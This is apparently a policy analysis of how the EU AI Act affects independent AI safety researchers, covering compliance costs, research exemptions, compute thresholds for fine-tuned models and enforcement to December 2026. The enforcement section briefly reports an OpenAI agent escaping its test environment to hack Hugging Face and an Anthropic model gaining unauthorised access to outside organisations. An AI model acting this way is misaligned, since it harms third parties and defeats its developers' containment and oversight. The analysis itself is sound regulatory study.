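The best-known estimates of the AI Act's costs are for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that an average high-risk system costing about €170,000 would need €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's cost in total. A supporting study estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, more than the average system costs. A company that already has a quality management system would avoid much of this, so the two sets of figures rest on different assumptions.

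The cost estimates in the 2021 assessment don't fit frontier developers, although commentators often apply them to AI companies in general. The assessment could not include the cost of the duties for general-purpose models, because the Council and the Parliament added that chapter after the Commission had made its proposal.

The most relevant official figure for model providers is the cost of training, which the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* puts in the tens of millions of euros for a model at the 10^25 threshold. This figure indicates the likely budgets of the smallest regulated providers, not their compliance costs.

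DeepSeek's published spending suggests that the figure is about right, or slightly high. The company reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At the same cost per operation, training a model at the threshold of 10^25 operations would cost about $17 million (5.6 × 10/3.3).

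Suppose that complying with the model rules takes 20 specialists at $250,000 each, or $5 million a year. This number is invented, but the comparison it allows doesn't depend much on the exact amount:

| Developer's annual spending | Compliance as a share of spending |
|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% |

The real difference should be smaller, because a large developer has more models to test and report on. The duties still include a large fixed cost, and under the GDPR such costs were one likely reason small firms paid proportionally more. The rules are probably a minor expense for the largest developers, but they could be a serious burden for a new company just above the threshold or a publicly funded project that released a model of that size.

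Staff time may also matter more than money. The staff who can explain a dangerous-capability test to a regulator are often the same people who design the tests. If a developer has 100 safety researchers and each spends a tenth of their time on Model Reports and follow-up questions, it loses the equivalent of ten researchers. Some of that time isn't additional, since several developers wrote safety frameworks and published test results before the code existed. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that other companies had never released a framework. Those companies have more work to do, but the rules are also more likely to make them do safety research they would otherwise have skipped.

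### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the office's new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who drafted the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit.

On 24 August, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers and asked extra questions of those with systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

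The AI Office faced its first test in the summer of 2026, with two incidents. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

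In September a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. External evaluation is therefore among the first things the AI Office has checked, which should make developers take that part of the code seriously.

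By November, the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU and what had changed since (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

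Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, and no court has decided the question. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and both incidents happened during testing. But the Act explicitly includes risks from a model's development in the duty to assess systemic risks, and Stanciuc reports that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion would also be a weaker defence if a tested model was already on the market.

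Whether the AI Act covers internal testing will directly affect safety research, because accidents are most likely during tests for dangerous abilities. If it does, developers will have a stronger reason to contain their models properly, but they may also run fewer realistic tests or keep outsiders away from the riskiest ones, as drug companies avoided new partners after the GDPR. Exempting internal testing would remove most of that legal risk, but also most of the AI Office's power over a stage at which models have already caused harm. Both predictions are speculative, since no developer has yet faced a penalty under these rules.

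### Launches delayed in the EU

A developer can also respond to a law by keeping its product out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main concern was how the GDPR applied to training on Europeans' data. Apple held back its AI features in the EU that year, blaming the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and released them there in 2025.

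These cases are anecdotal, and companies have an interest in blaming laws they want to weaken. Neither company named the AI Act as the main obstacle, so a delayed AI product is not necessarily evidence about the Act. If a company did withhold a model because of the Act, European safety researchers would be hurt even if the Act placed no duties on them, because they would have to study the model through partners abroad or wait for its European release.

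## What the AI Act requires of independent safety researchers

The AI Act places few duties on researchers who only study other people's models. How far they have to comply when they release a model or tool of their own, or try one out on the public, depends largely on four provisions:

| Provision | What it exempts | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, and their output | When the system or model has any other purpose |
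| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service | At release or first use; tests in real-world conditions are never exempt |
| Article 2(12) | AI systems released under free and open-source licences | High-risk systems, prohibited practices and systems with transparency duties |
| Article 53(2) | Openly released general-purpose models, from two documentation duties | Systemic-risk models; a copyright policy and a training summary remain compulsory for all |

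Article 2(6) exempts a system as long as research is its only purpose. Article 2(8) exempts work on any system, including a future commercial product, but only until somebody places it on the market or puts it into service. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, "putting into service" means supplying an AI system to a user for the first time, or using it oneself in the EU, for its intended purpose. This doesn't have to be commercial, so a university that builds a system for its own staff can put it into service without selling anything.

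None of these provisions changes data protection obligations. A group that studies real conversations still has to comply with the GDPR, though the GDPR's own research provisions may ease some of its obligations.

The open-source exemption for models has conditions that a safety group might not expect. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, although a group worried about misuse might well choose one. Giving academics free access while charging companies doesn't qualify either. The Commission does accept proportionate restrictions on uses that would endanger public safety, as well as checks on who downloads the model. The group may use personal data from those checks only for security, because the Commission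 otherwise treats the data as a form of payment.

### What "sole purpose" means

Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that the research exemption in Article 2(6) covers only systems that a research group uses itself or hands directly to a research partner. On their reading, a system that could also serve product development fails the "sole purpose" test, which makes partnerships with companies risky. Publishing a system also ends the exemption, because the clause mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market.

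A research group would be exempt while it worked in private but could lose the exemption by releasing its code and models. This would be a serious problem for AI research, since major conferences encourage authors to release both so that others can check the results.

Wernick and Meding cite another legal scholar, Mantelero, who, however, considers the AI Act largely inapplicable to research. Much depends on whether publishing a model is a "commercial activity", because a model is placed on the market only if it is supplied as part of one. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's manual on EU product law, this depends on factors such as how regularly someone supplies products and with what intention. Nonprofits can engage in commercial activity, but occasional supply by a charity doesn't count.

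Wernick and Meding prefer a broad reading of "commercial", arguing that a narrow one would exempt public bodies from the Act even though many high-risk uses are in public services. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the Act already covers a public body that builds a system for its own use, which counts as putting it into service. However, the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market, with no exception for universities. A university that publishes one model alongside a paper has a fairly good case that it is outside the Act, but the case is much weaker for a nonprofit that releases tools every month and sells support for them.

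The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are more permissive about laboratory work. Their example is research into how people respond to subliminal or deceptive AI, which Article 2(6) permits even though the Act bans harmful manipulation. Neither set of guidelines is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exemptions mean. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, EOC's copy of a Commission notice, reports that researchers and companies have asked for more guidance, especially on pre-clinical research and product development, but neither topic is close to AI safety.

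### Could companies exploit the exemption?

A generous reading of the scientific exemption would also help companies avoid their duties. Wernick and Meding acknowledge this risk and note that some commentators would let the research units of large companies use it in certain circumstances. A frontier developer could keep its strongest model in-house, use it for AI research and say the model is only for scientific research.

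Apollo Research concludes that internal use brings a model under the AI Act, unless the developer made and uses it solely for scientific research and development, but it calls the question open. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot seems to meet this test. A model that only runs experiments is harder to classify, because the findings may be used in the next product.

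Article 2(6) applies the same wording to companies and universities. A strict reading aimed at frontier developers would therefore also bind small labs, unless the Commission or the courts find a way to distinguish the two.

### A university group testing a public chatbot

Suppose a university group sends thousands of prompts to a commercial chatbot to see when it gives dangerous advice. The group isn't a provider, because it has not developed or released anything. It is probably a deployer, since that term covers any organisation that uses an AI system under its authority. Neither research exemption clearly applies, because the chatbot is already on the market and its developer did not make it solely for research.

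This matters little in practice because deployers of an ordinary chatbot have few duties. They must label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's final guidelines count a realistic image as a possible deepfake even if the person or event in it never existed. Researchers who clearly label the examples in their papers as AI output should easily comply.

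Tests of prohibited behaviour are a greater concern. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices tell deployers not to use AI systems in prohibited ways, "including not to bypass any safety guardrails". Bypassing guardrails is much of what safety testers do. Most of their tests are still lawful under the AI Act because they involve behaviour that is not on its list of prohibited practices, such as getting a chatbot to explain a dangerous chemical reaction. An experiment on manipulation should also be lawful if it is unlikely to cause participants significant harm, because the ban applies only to manipulation that causes or is likely to cause such harm.

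The newest prohibition, which applies from 2 December 2026, leaves less room for safety testing. Cooley explains that it covers deployers who use a system for the purpose of generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A tester who checks whether a commercial image generator blocks such requests may be doing this. For intimate images, testers could use pictures of adult volunteers who have given explicit consent. For child sexual abuse material, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the ban is subject to a "without right" defence under national law, so whether any testing is lawful may differ between countries. Wernick and Meding warn more generally that in-house research on a prohibited system that someone else built could make the researchers liable as deployers.

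### A nonprofit evaluator under contract

The rules are simpler for a nonprofit that a developer hires to test an unreleased model. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, whether or not the developer's own staff do it. Testing the model does not make the nonprofit its provider, so the developer remains responsible for the model.

The Commission also excludes evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) from its count of training operations, so developers don't need to limit an evaluator's tests to keep a model below the 10^25 threshold.

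Evaluators often build their own AI tools, such as a system that grades thousands of a model's answers. Using such a tool in-house can make the evaluator a provider, because doing so puts an AI system into service. It is unclear whether paid testing counts as "scientific research", but this makes little difference to the evaluator's obligations, because grading a chatbot's answers is not normally a high-risk use.

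Most of the evaluator's obligations will come from its contract, which will probably include the Code of Practice's terms on security and confidentiality. These terms may change. The Commission acknowledges that external evaluation is still developing and that its methods are inconsistent, and says the AI Office may develop a common approach if necessary. This could save small evaluators from adapting to each developer's demands, but it could also set a standard that only well-funded evaluators can afford.

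### A group that publishes a fine-tuned model

Many safety experiments involve fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further to change its behaviour. A group might fine-tune an open-weight model, which anyone can download, to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. The group could become the provider of a new general-purpose model if it publishes the modified model.

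The Commission's main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. With the approximation used for the 10^25 threshold, its training took

6 × 8 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 7.2 × 10^23 operations,

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10^23. If the group fine-tunes the model on 50,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, or 10^8 tokens in total, it uses

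6 × 8 × 10^9 × 10^8 = 4.8 × 10^18 operations.

The group would have to do 50,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. The number of parameters is in both calculations and cancels out, so comparing tokens is a simpler check. The group would need a third of 15 trillion tokens, or 5 trillion. At the cost per operation that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, training on that many would cost about $400,000.

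Sometimes nobody outside the company knows how much computing the original took. If the group can't estimate it, the Commission uses fixed thresholds instead:

| Original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 operations (a third of 10^23) |
| Systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 operations (a third of 10^25) |

The fixed threshold in this example is about seven times lower than the usual one, but the group's compute is still almost 7,000 times below it. A group that did cross a threshold would usually have to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model was a systemic-risk model, the group would take on all the duties of a systemic-risk provider, including risk assessment and incident reporting.

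The one-third computing threshold only indicates whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the Commission's underlying test. Removing a powerful model's safeguards could greatly change its risk with very little computing. In its FAQ, the Commission treats the threshold as decisive and says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so a small lab can probably rely on the threshold. A lab that publishes a deliberately dangerous version of a very capable model has less reason to do so.

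Groups that train their own models from scratch are also mostly outside the rules. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, for example, would take 8.4 × 10^22 operations, just under the 10^23 threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission raised the threshold from an earlier draft because it decided that some of the smaller models it had used as examples, which academics and nonprofits had trained purely for research, were not typical of what the law should cover.

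The way a group publishes a model can create other duties. Adding a user interface turns the model into an AI system, so a group that puts a demonstration chatbot online may have to tell visitors that they are talking to a machine and mark the output as AI-generated. The open-source exemption doesn't cover these transparency duties.

Wernick and Meding suggest that authors might keep a release out of the high-risk category by stating that it is intended only for scientific research. But they point out that this limit would disqualify a general-purpose model from the open-source exemption. A larger public project therefore has to choose between the limit and the exemption, while a group below the computing thresholds can ignore the conflict.

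### A startup selling a monitoring tool

A startup that sells software to monitor AI agents and alert a human when something looks dangerous is a provider, because it places an AI system on the market. The research exemptions stop applying to it once it makes its first sale, and its duties then depend mostly on whether the tool is high-risk.

Whether a tool counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. According to Mayer Brown's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a provider is treated as intending high-risk uses if it presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude those uses.

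Safety tools are especially likely to be affected. The draft guidelines count detecting harmful situations and supervising another system as safety functions, but not quality control. A monitor that prevents an AI-controlled medical device from harming patients could therefore be a high-risk safety component, while similar software that catches errors in advertising copy would not be. A tool that records what employees ask an AI agent to do and flags individuals could also be high-risk, because the draft's broad interpretation of "worker's management" includes monitoring.

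The startup can avoid most of these duties by excluding high-risk uses in its documents, but it would then lose customers such as hospitals, where a good monitor might prevent the most harm. If it accepts such customers, it has to comply once the postponed high-risk rules apply. The guidelines were only a draft, so the boundary between safety and quality control may still change.

The startup also has some rights if it builds its tool on another company's general-purpose model. It is normally entitled to the information that providers must give companies building on their models, and it can complain to the AI Office if the provider breaks the rules.

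### A team testing a high-risk system on real users

The research exemptions are least helpful to a team that wants to study people using a high-risk system in real life. Suppose the team has built an AI system that scores exams, which is a high-risk use, and wants to know whether teachers notice its mistakes. Article 2(8) exempts testing the system on old exams in a laboratory, but not testing it on current students in a school.

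The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices illustrate this with a city that wants to test facial recognition on volunteers during carnival. The city can comply with all the rules for such systems, join a regulatory sandbox (a testing scheme supervised by an authority), or follow the special rules for real-world testing in Articles 60 and 61. The special rules require, among other things, a testing plan and the participants' free and informed consent.

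Member states now have until August 2027 to open a sandbox, a year later than planned. The Digital Omnibus on AI also expanded opportunities for real-world testing outside sandboxes, according to ACT, a trade association for small technology companies. ACT welcomed the change but cautioned that the value of the new EU-level sandbox depends on entry requirements the Commission has not fully specified.

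It remains unclear whether a team can avoid the AI Act's requirements by building a system solely for research. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover real-world testing, but the one in Article 2(6) has no such limit. On a literal reading, a purely scientific system could be tested in a school without any duties under the Act, while the same test of a future product would need a plan and consent. A regulator might well reject this reading if the students' real grades were at stake. The Act's definition of real-world testing adds to the confusion because it describes tests that help to verify whether a system complies with the Act, which is usually not what a safety team wants to learn.

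A study of covert persuasion may need participants who don't know they are talking to a machine, but the Act normally requires chatbot providers to ensure that people are told. A system the team built only for research is probably exempt, but one built on a commercial chatbot may not be, because Recital 25 keeps systems that weren't built solely for research under the Act even when researchers use them.

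### Relief for small organisations

The AI Act makes some of its rules easier for small and medium-sized enterprises. Under the EU definition, these have fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. The Digital Omnibus on AI extended much of this relief to "small mid-caps", which Orrick describes as companies with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Both groups get:

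- simpler technical documentation
- a quality management system that can be proportionate to their size
- priority access to regulatory sandboxes
- lower maximum fines

For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small enterprise, it is whichever is lower, so a startup with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of at most €60,000 instead of €15 million.

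A nonprofit can claim the relief only if it counts as an enterprise, which the EU defines as any entity engaged in an economic activity, whatever its legal form. An evaluator that regularly sells tests should qualify, but a nonprofit that is funded by grants and gives its work away may not. Most public universities don't qualify, both because they are too large and because the definition generally excludes bodies in which the state controls a quarter or more of the votes. Wernick and Meding propose giving research institutions the same privileges as small companies when they have to comply with the Act.

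Claiming the relief could also weaken a nonprofit's case for the exemptions. A nonprofit that calls itself an enterprise is saying that it engages in economic activity, which makes it harder to argue that its published models are not part of a "commercial activity". A grant-funded lab may be safest relying on the exemptions without claiming the relief.

The relief mostly concerns high-risk systems, so it will help the monitoring startup far more than the university group or the evaluator. ACT complains that the Omnibus gave small companies no comparable relief from the general-purpose model rules. It also points out that postponing the high-risk rules doesn't make compliance cheaper, and that there may be too few bodies qualified to assess high-risk products.

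### Which burdens come from the law?

Wernick and Meding expect the AI Act to burden researchers much as the GDPR did, through uncertainty more than fines. They think regulators are unlikely to pursue research organisations, but they expect legal departments to be overly cautious and some researchers to withhold models they could lawfully publish. They put the probability that the Act will influence research at more than 50%, which is a judgment based on the GDPR rather than a measurement, and "influence" could mean anything from an extra form to an abandoned project. One of the studies they cite found that only about a sixth of doctors felt very familiar with the GDPR well after it had taken effect, which suggests that many AI researchers will also take years to learn the rules.

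Some of the burden already comes from conference rules as well as the law. The research ethics rules of ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, require compliance with the AI Act, according to Wernick and Meding. An American group with no users in Europe may therefore have to check whether its work complies before submitting a paper there.

Many of the obstacles that safety researchers face would remain if the EU repealed the Act tomorrow:

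| Obstacle | Main source | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice on whether a release is "commercial" | AI Act | The Commission, through guidance, or the courts |
| Testing plans and consent for high-risk trials | AI Act, with the GDPR | EU lawmakers |
| A closed account after sending harmful prompts | Developer's terms of use | The developer, or lawmakers |
| Access only for approved applicants | Developer's policy | The developer, or the AI Office through the Code of Practice |
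| Strict security demands on evaluators | Developer's policy and its security duties under the AI Act | The developer, within limits set by the AI Office |

A research exemption frees researchers from duties under the AI Act, but not from the terms they accepted when they opened an account with a developer. The developer may forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards and close the account of anyone who tries, partly because a tester's prompts can look just like an attacker's.

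Account closures can also distort results. Suppose a group plans 1,000 prompts on mild risks and 1,000 on severe ones, and the model gives harmful answers to 2% of the mild prompts and 10% of the severe ones. The full study would find 120 harmful answers in 2,000, or 6%. If the developer closes the account after the group has run all the mild prompts but only 200 severe ones, the group would find 40 in 1,200, or 3.3%. The model would appear almost twice as safe as it is, unless the group reported the two categories separately.

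The most direct remedy would be a safe harbour, a rule that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans if they meet certain conditions. The Code of Practice already contains a limited version for evaluators who have been given access by a developer. Lawmakers could extend it to anyone who meets similar conditions. Developers would need a way to recognise these testers, perhaps by registering them in advance, or attackers could claim the same protection. Registration would create paperwork, which would be hardest on individuals and small groups.

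Researchers could separate the burden of account bans from that of uncertainty about publishing modified models by comparing projects on open-weight and closed models, inside and outside the EU. Account bans affect only closed models and apply similarly everywhere, while the uncertainty mostly affects work on open weights. If European groups published fewer modified open-weight models after August 2025 while American groups did not, the AI Act would be a likely cause. The ICML rule would make this comparison less clear because it also gives American groups a reason to publish fewer.

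## Which effects would recur, and who would bear them

The GDPR's effects should recur under the AI Act only where their causes recur. The table compares seven mechanisms, starting with the best-supported prediction. A prediction is graded strong if there is good evidence for the mechanism under the GDPR and its cause is clearly present under the AI Act. The grades apply to the direction of an effect, not its size.

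| Mechanism | Likely cause under the GDPR | Does the AI Act share it? | Who would bear the cost | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Similar legal work for every organisation that handles personal data | Yes, for anyone with duties | Small providers, such as safety startups | Strong |
| Institutional over-caution | Vague terms, high fines and no reward for approving research | Yes, the exemptions are new and lawyers dispute them | University groups, especially in projects with several partners | Moderate |
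| Dropping of small suppliers | Websites couldn't judge a supplier's legal risk | Partly, but developers also need more evaluators | New and academic evaluators | Moderate |
| Investor retreat | Foreign investors couldn't tell how regulators would apply the law | Yes, for high-risk products | European startups seeking American money | Moderate |
| Refusal of access | Companies could cite the law, and outsiders couldn't check | Yes, and security duties add another reason | Researchers outside the developers | Moderate for users' conversations, weak for models |
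| Avoidance of new partners | Partners shared liability for harm to patients | Mostly not, since developers remain responsible for their models | Young safety groups | Weak |
| Lost data | Limits on reusing and sharing personal data | No, these limits still come from the GDPR | Groups that study real conversations | Weak |

The one strong prediction covers only organisations that have duties under the AI Act, and few independent researchers do. For most independent researchers, over-caution is the bigger concern. The AI Act recreates almost exactly what caused over-caution under the GDPR, but the evidence for this effect consists mainly of interviews and individual cases. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a case at a major European public institution, where economists collecting prices from websites had to limit the collection in case they accidentally picked up personal data from public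 product reviews. This somewhat reduced the quality of their data.

In drug trials, by contrast, the evidence that companies avoided new partners is fairly good, but the AI Act mostly lacks the shared liability that probably caused this avoidance.

When a developer refuses access to outside testers, it will be hard to tell whether the AI Act is the cause, because developers already control outside testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers withheld details of their models and gave evaluators very little time. Some of those reports date from before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on AI models.

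Even researchers who get access may not be independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects. Groups that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, funding or model access were at most partly independent. The sample is small and includes only well-documented projects, but a European safety group is in a similar position if a developer can withdraw its access at any time.

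### The burden as a share of the budget

A simple formula shows how a law can cost large developers far more money and still weigh more heavily on small labs:

burden share = (L + p × F + D) / B

L is the cost of finding out whether the law applies, p is the chance that it does, and F is the fixed cost of complying if it does. D is the cost of delay or lost access, and B is the yearly budget. All the figures below are invented.

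| | Ten-person evaluator | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget (B) | €1.5 million | €5 billion |
| Finding out whether the law applies (L) | €20,000 | €1 million |
| Chance that it applies (p) | 10% | 100% |
| Fixed cost if it applies (F) | €150,000 | €20 million |
| Delay or lost access (D) | €30,000 | €30 million |
| Expected cost | €65,000 | €51 million |
| Burden share | 4.3% | 1.0% |

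The developer pays almost 800 times as much as the evaluator, but its budget is more than 3,000 times as large, so compliance takes up a larger share of the evaluator's budget. The same is true whenever the developer pays more than the evaluator but the ratio of their costs is smaller than the ratio of their budgets.

The developer's burden share would exceed the evaluator's if the developer's total cost rose above about €217 million, which is 4.3% of €5 billion. Compliance work alone is unlikely to cost that much, but a delayed European launch might.

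The evaluator's burden depends heavily on the chance that the law applies:

| Chance that the law applies | Evaluator's expected cost | Burden share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €50,000 | 3.3% |
| 10% | €65,000 | 4.3% |
| 50% | €125,000 | 8.3% |
| 100% | €200,000 | 13.3% |

In the first row, the law doesn't apply to the evaluator, but the evaluator still loses 3.3% of its budget because it has to pay for legal advice and wait for the answer. An exemption that only a lawyer can interpret therefore removes less of the burden than it seems to.

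The expected cost is also an average that no single lab would pay. If ten such evaluators each have a 10% chance of being covered, nine would typically pay €50,000 and one would pay €200,000. A lab that can't risk losing 13% of its budget may drop the project before asking a lawyer. In that case, the formula would understate the loss because it leaves out the value of the abandoned research.

Developers can also pass costs on to evaluators. If the developer requires the evaluator to build a €100,000 secure room and the evaluator can't charge for it, the evaluator's burden rises from 4.3% to 11%. The same room would cost the developer 0.002% of its budget. Who pays for security could therefore matter more to small evaluators than most of their own legal duties.

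### Did the rules or the uncertainty do the harm?

Martin and von Grafenstein concluded that the GDPR is significantly harming innovation in Europe, and that benefits such as new compliance software do not make up for the harm. They had expected to find only modest effects. They think university research, and medical research in particular, may be among the worst affected because it combines sensitive data, small budgets and very cautious institutions.

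The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Martin and von Grafenstein note that most of the measured effects are small and that the data rarely go beyond 2021. They reject some of the best-known economic studies, so they rely heavily on surveys of German firms. In one series of surveys, the share of firms that said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI rose from 34% in 2022 and 2023 to 52% in 2024. But many firms adopted AI in those years, so more of them had a chance to run into the law, and the share could have risen even if the GDPR had not become more of an obstacle.

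The two disagree about the remedy. Martin, a political scientist, blames the rules themselves. He wants lawmakers to loosen the limits on collecting, using and sharing data, and to make clear that the research exemptions fully cover industry research. He argues that fewer restrictions would automatically mean less compliance work, while simplifying only the paperwork would probably achieve little.

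Von Grafenstein, a legal scholar, thinks legal uncertainty did most of the harm. He points out that the GDPR's research provisions already give researchers, including those in private companies, a lot of freedom. But he thinks they often can't use it because institutions misread the law, and he finds Germany's compliance culture extraordinarily risk-averse. He would focus on interpreting the law more clearly and making procedures more efficient.

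No study has separated the two causes, and the health research cases give evidence for both. The Nordic arthritis researchers blamed their institutions' interpretation of the GDPR, but guidance could not have removed the extra steps that Finland's national law required.

The burden formula suggests that the answer depends on who is asking. Martin's remedy mainly reduces F, the cost of complying, and von Grafenstein's mainly reduces L and D, the costs of advice and delay. For the invented evaluator with a 10% chance of being covered, halving F saves €7,500, while halving L and D saves €25,000. For a startup with the same costs whose product is certainly covered, halving F saves €75,000. The two remedies are worth the same when the chance is one third. (Martin could fairly reply that simpler rules also leave less to be uncertain about, in which case his remedy would reduce all three costs.)

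Most independent safety researchers probably resemble the evaluator, so clearer guidance should help them more than lighter duties would. A startup that sells monitoring software to hospitals would gain more from lighter duties.

### Demand for safety research

A law can also create work for researchers. The Code of Practice requires its signatories to use external evaluators in many cases, and the AI Office needs outside expertise to check what developers tell it. The GDPR, by contrast, created demand for compliance software but did not require companies to pay outsiders to study their products.

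The clearest evidence of this demand is the AI Office's own spending. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical help with assessing systemic risks, divided into six lots. A consortium led by FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit founded in 2022, won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Over three years, the consortium will model how AI could contribute to attacks of these kinds, develop tests and try to make models misbehave, according to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The other members and subcontractors include SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI, which all specialise in AI or biological risks.

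Some of the money also goes to firms outside the field. In *AI safety project work* (2026), the consultancy Technopolis Group announces its project for the AI Office on sociotechnical risks.

These contracts exist because of the AI Act, but they are small. The six lots total €9 million, or €3 million a year if they all last three years, which is enough to fund two of the hypothetical ten-person evaluators. Governments also buy such work without an AI Act. SecureBio (2026) describes the EU contract as its second major government award for biological threat evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

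Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together, these private investments would average at least $400 million a year, more than a hundred times the AI Office's spending. Accenture's evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's.

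Smaller organisations have also benefited from this demand. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving similar access to METR, a nonprofit evaluator that will publish its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, so it was not a new partner. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and says the company is in early talks with several others.

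The AI Act is probably not the main cause of this private demand. Anthropic attributes its decision to a voluntary commitment from September 2026, and also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI made a similar commitment that month, and Kalkar and colleagues attribute both commitments to public and political pressure. OpenAI had previously promised much less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave its framework only 25% for having outsiders replicate its tests, partly because OpenAI would seek outside evaluation only when it thought this necessary. The Act may have contributed, since the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, just before the new commitments, but nobody can yet separate its effect from those of the other causes.

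Laws elsewhere will make this even harder. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. California and Connecticut have created voluntary schemes, in which the state approves evaluators but no developer has to hire one. Most governments have not gone as far as Illinois. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow for an independent third party. It concludes that states are building their own capacity for AI evaluation faster than they are requiring companies to undergo it. The Commission has also promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027, so public contracts may grow even if legal duties don't.

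More demand could also make evaluators less independent. Kalkar and colleagues compare the evaluation market with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go elsewhere if they disliked a rating. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator.

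Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law should make companies pay into a common fund, and that a separate administrator should choose the evaluators. They all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in the field's growth, but the conflict of interest they describe is real. Their plan would also require evaluators to be certified and regularly reviewed. That would add a fixed cost, though they want it to be proportionate to an evaluator's size and would reserve some of the fund for newcomers.

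New contracts can outweigh the compliance burden only for groups that sell something. If the invented evaluator keeps 10% of its revenue after costs, it needs €650,000 in extra contracts, equal to 43% of its budget, to recover its €65,000 burden. A university group with the same burden and no customers can't recover any of it this way, and may lose staff to evaluators that can now pay more.

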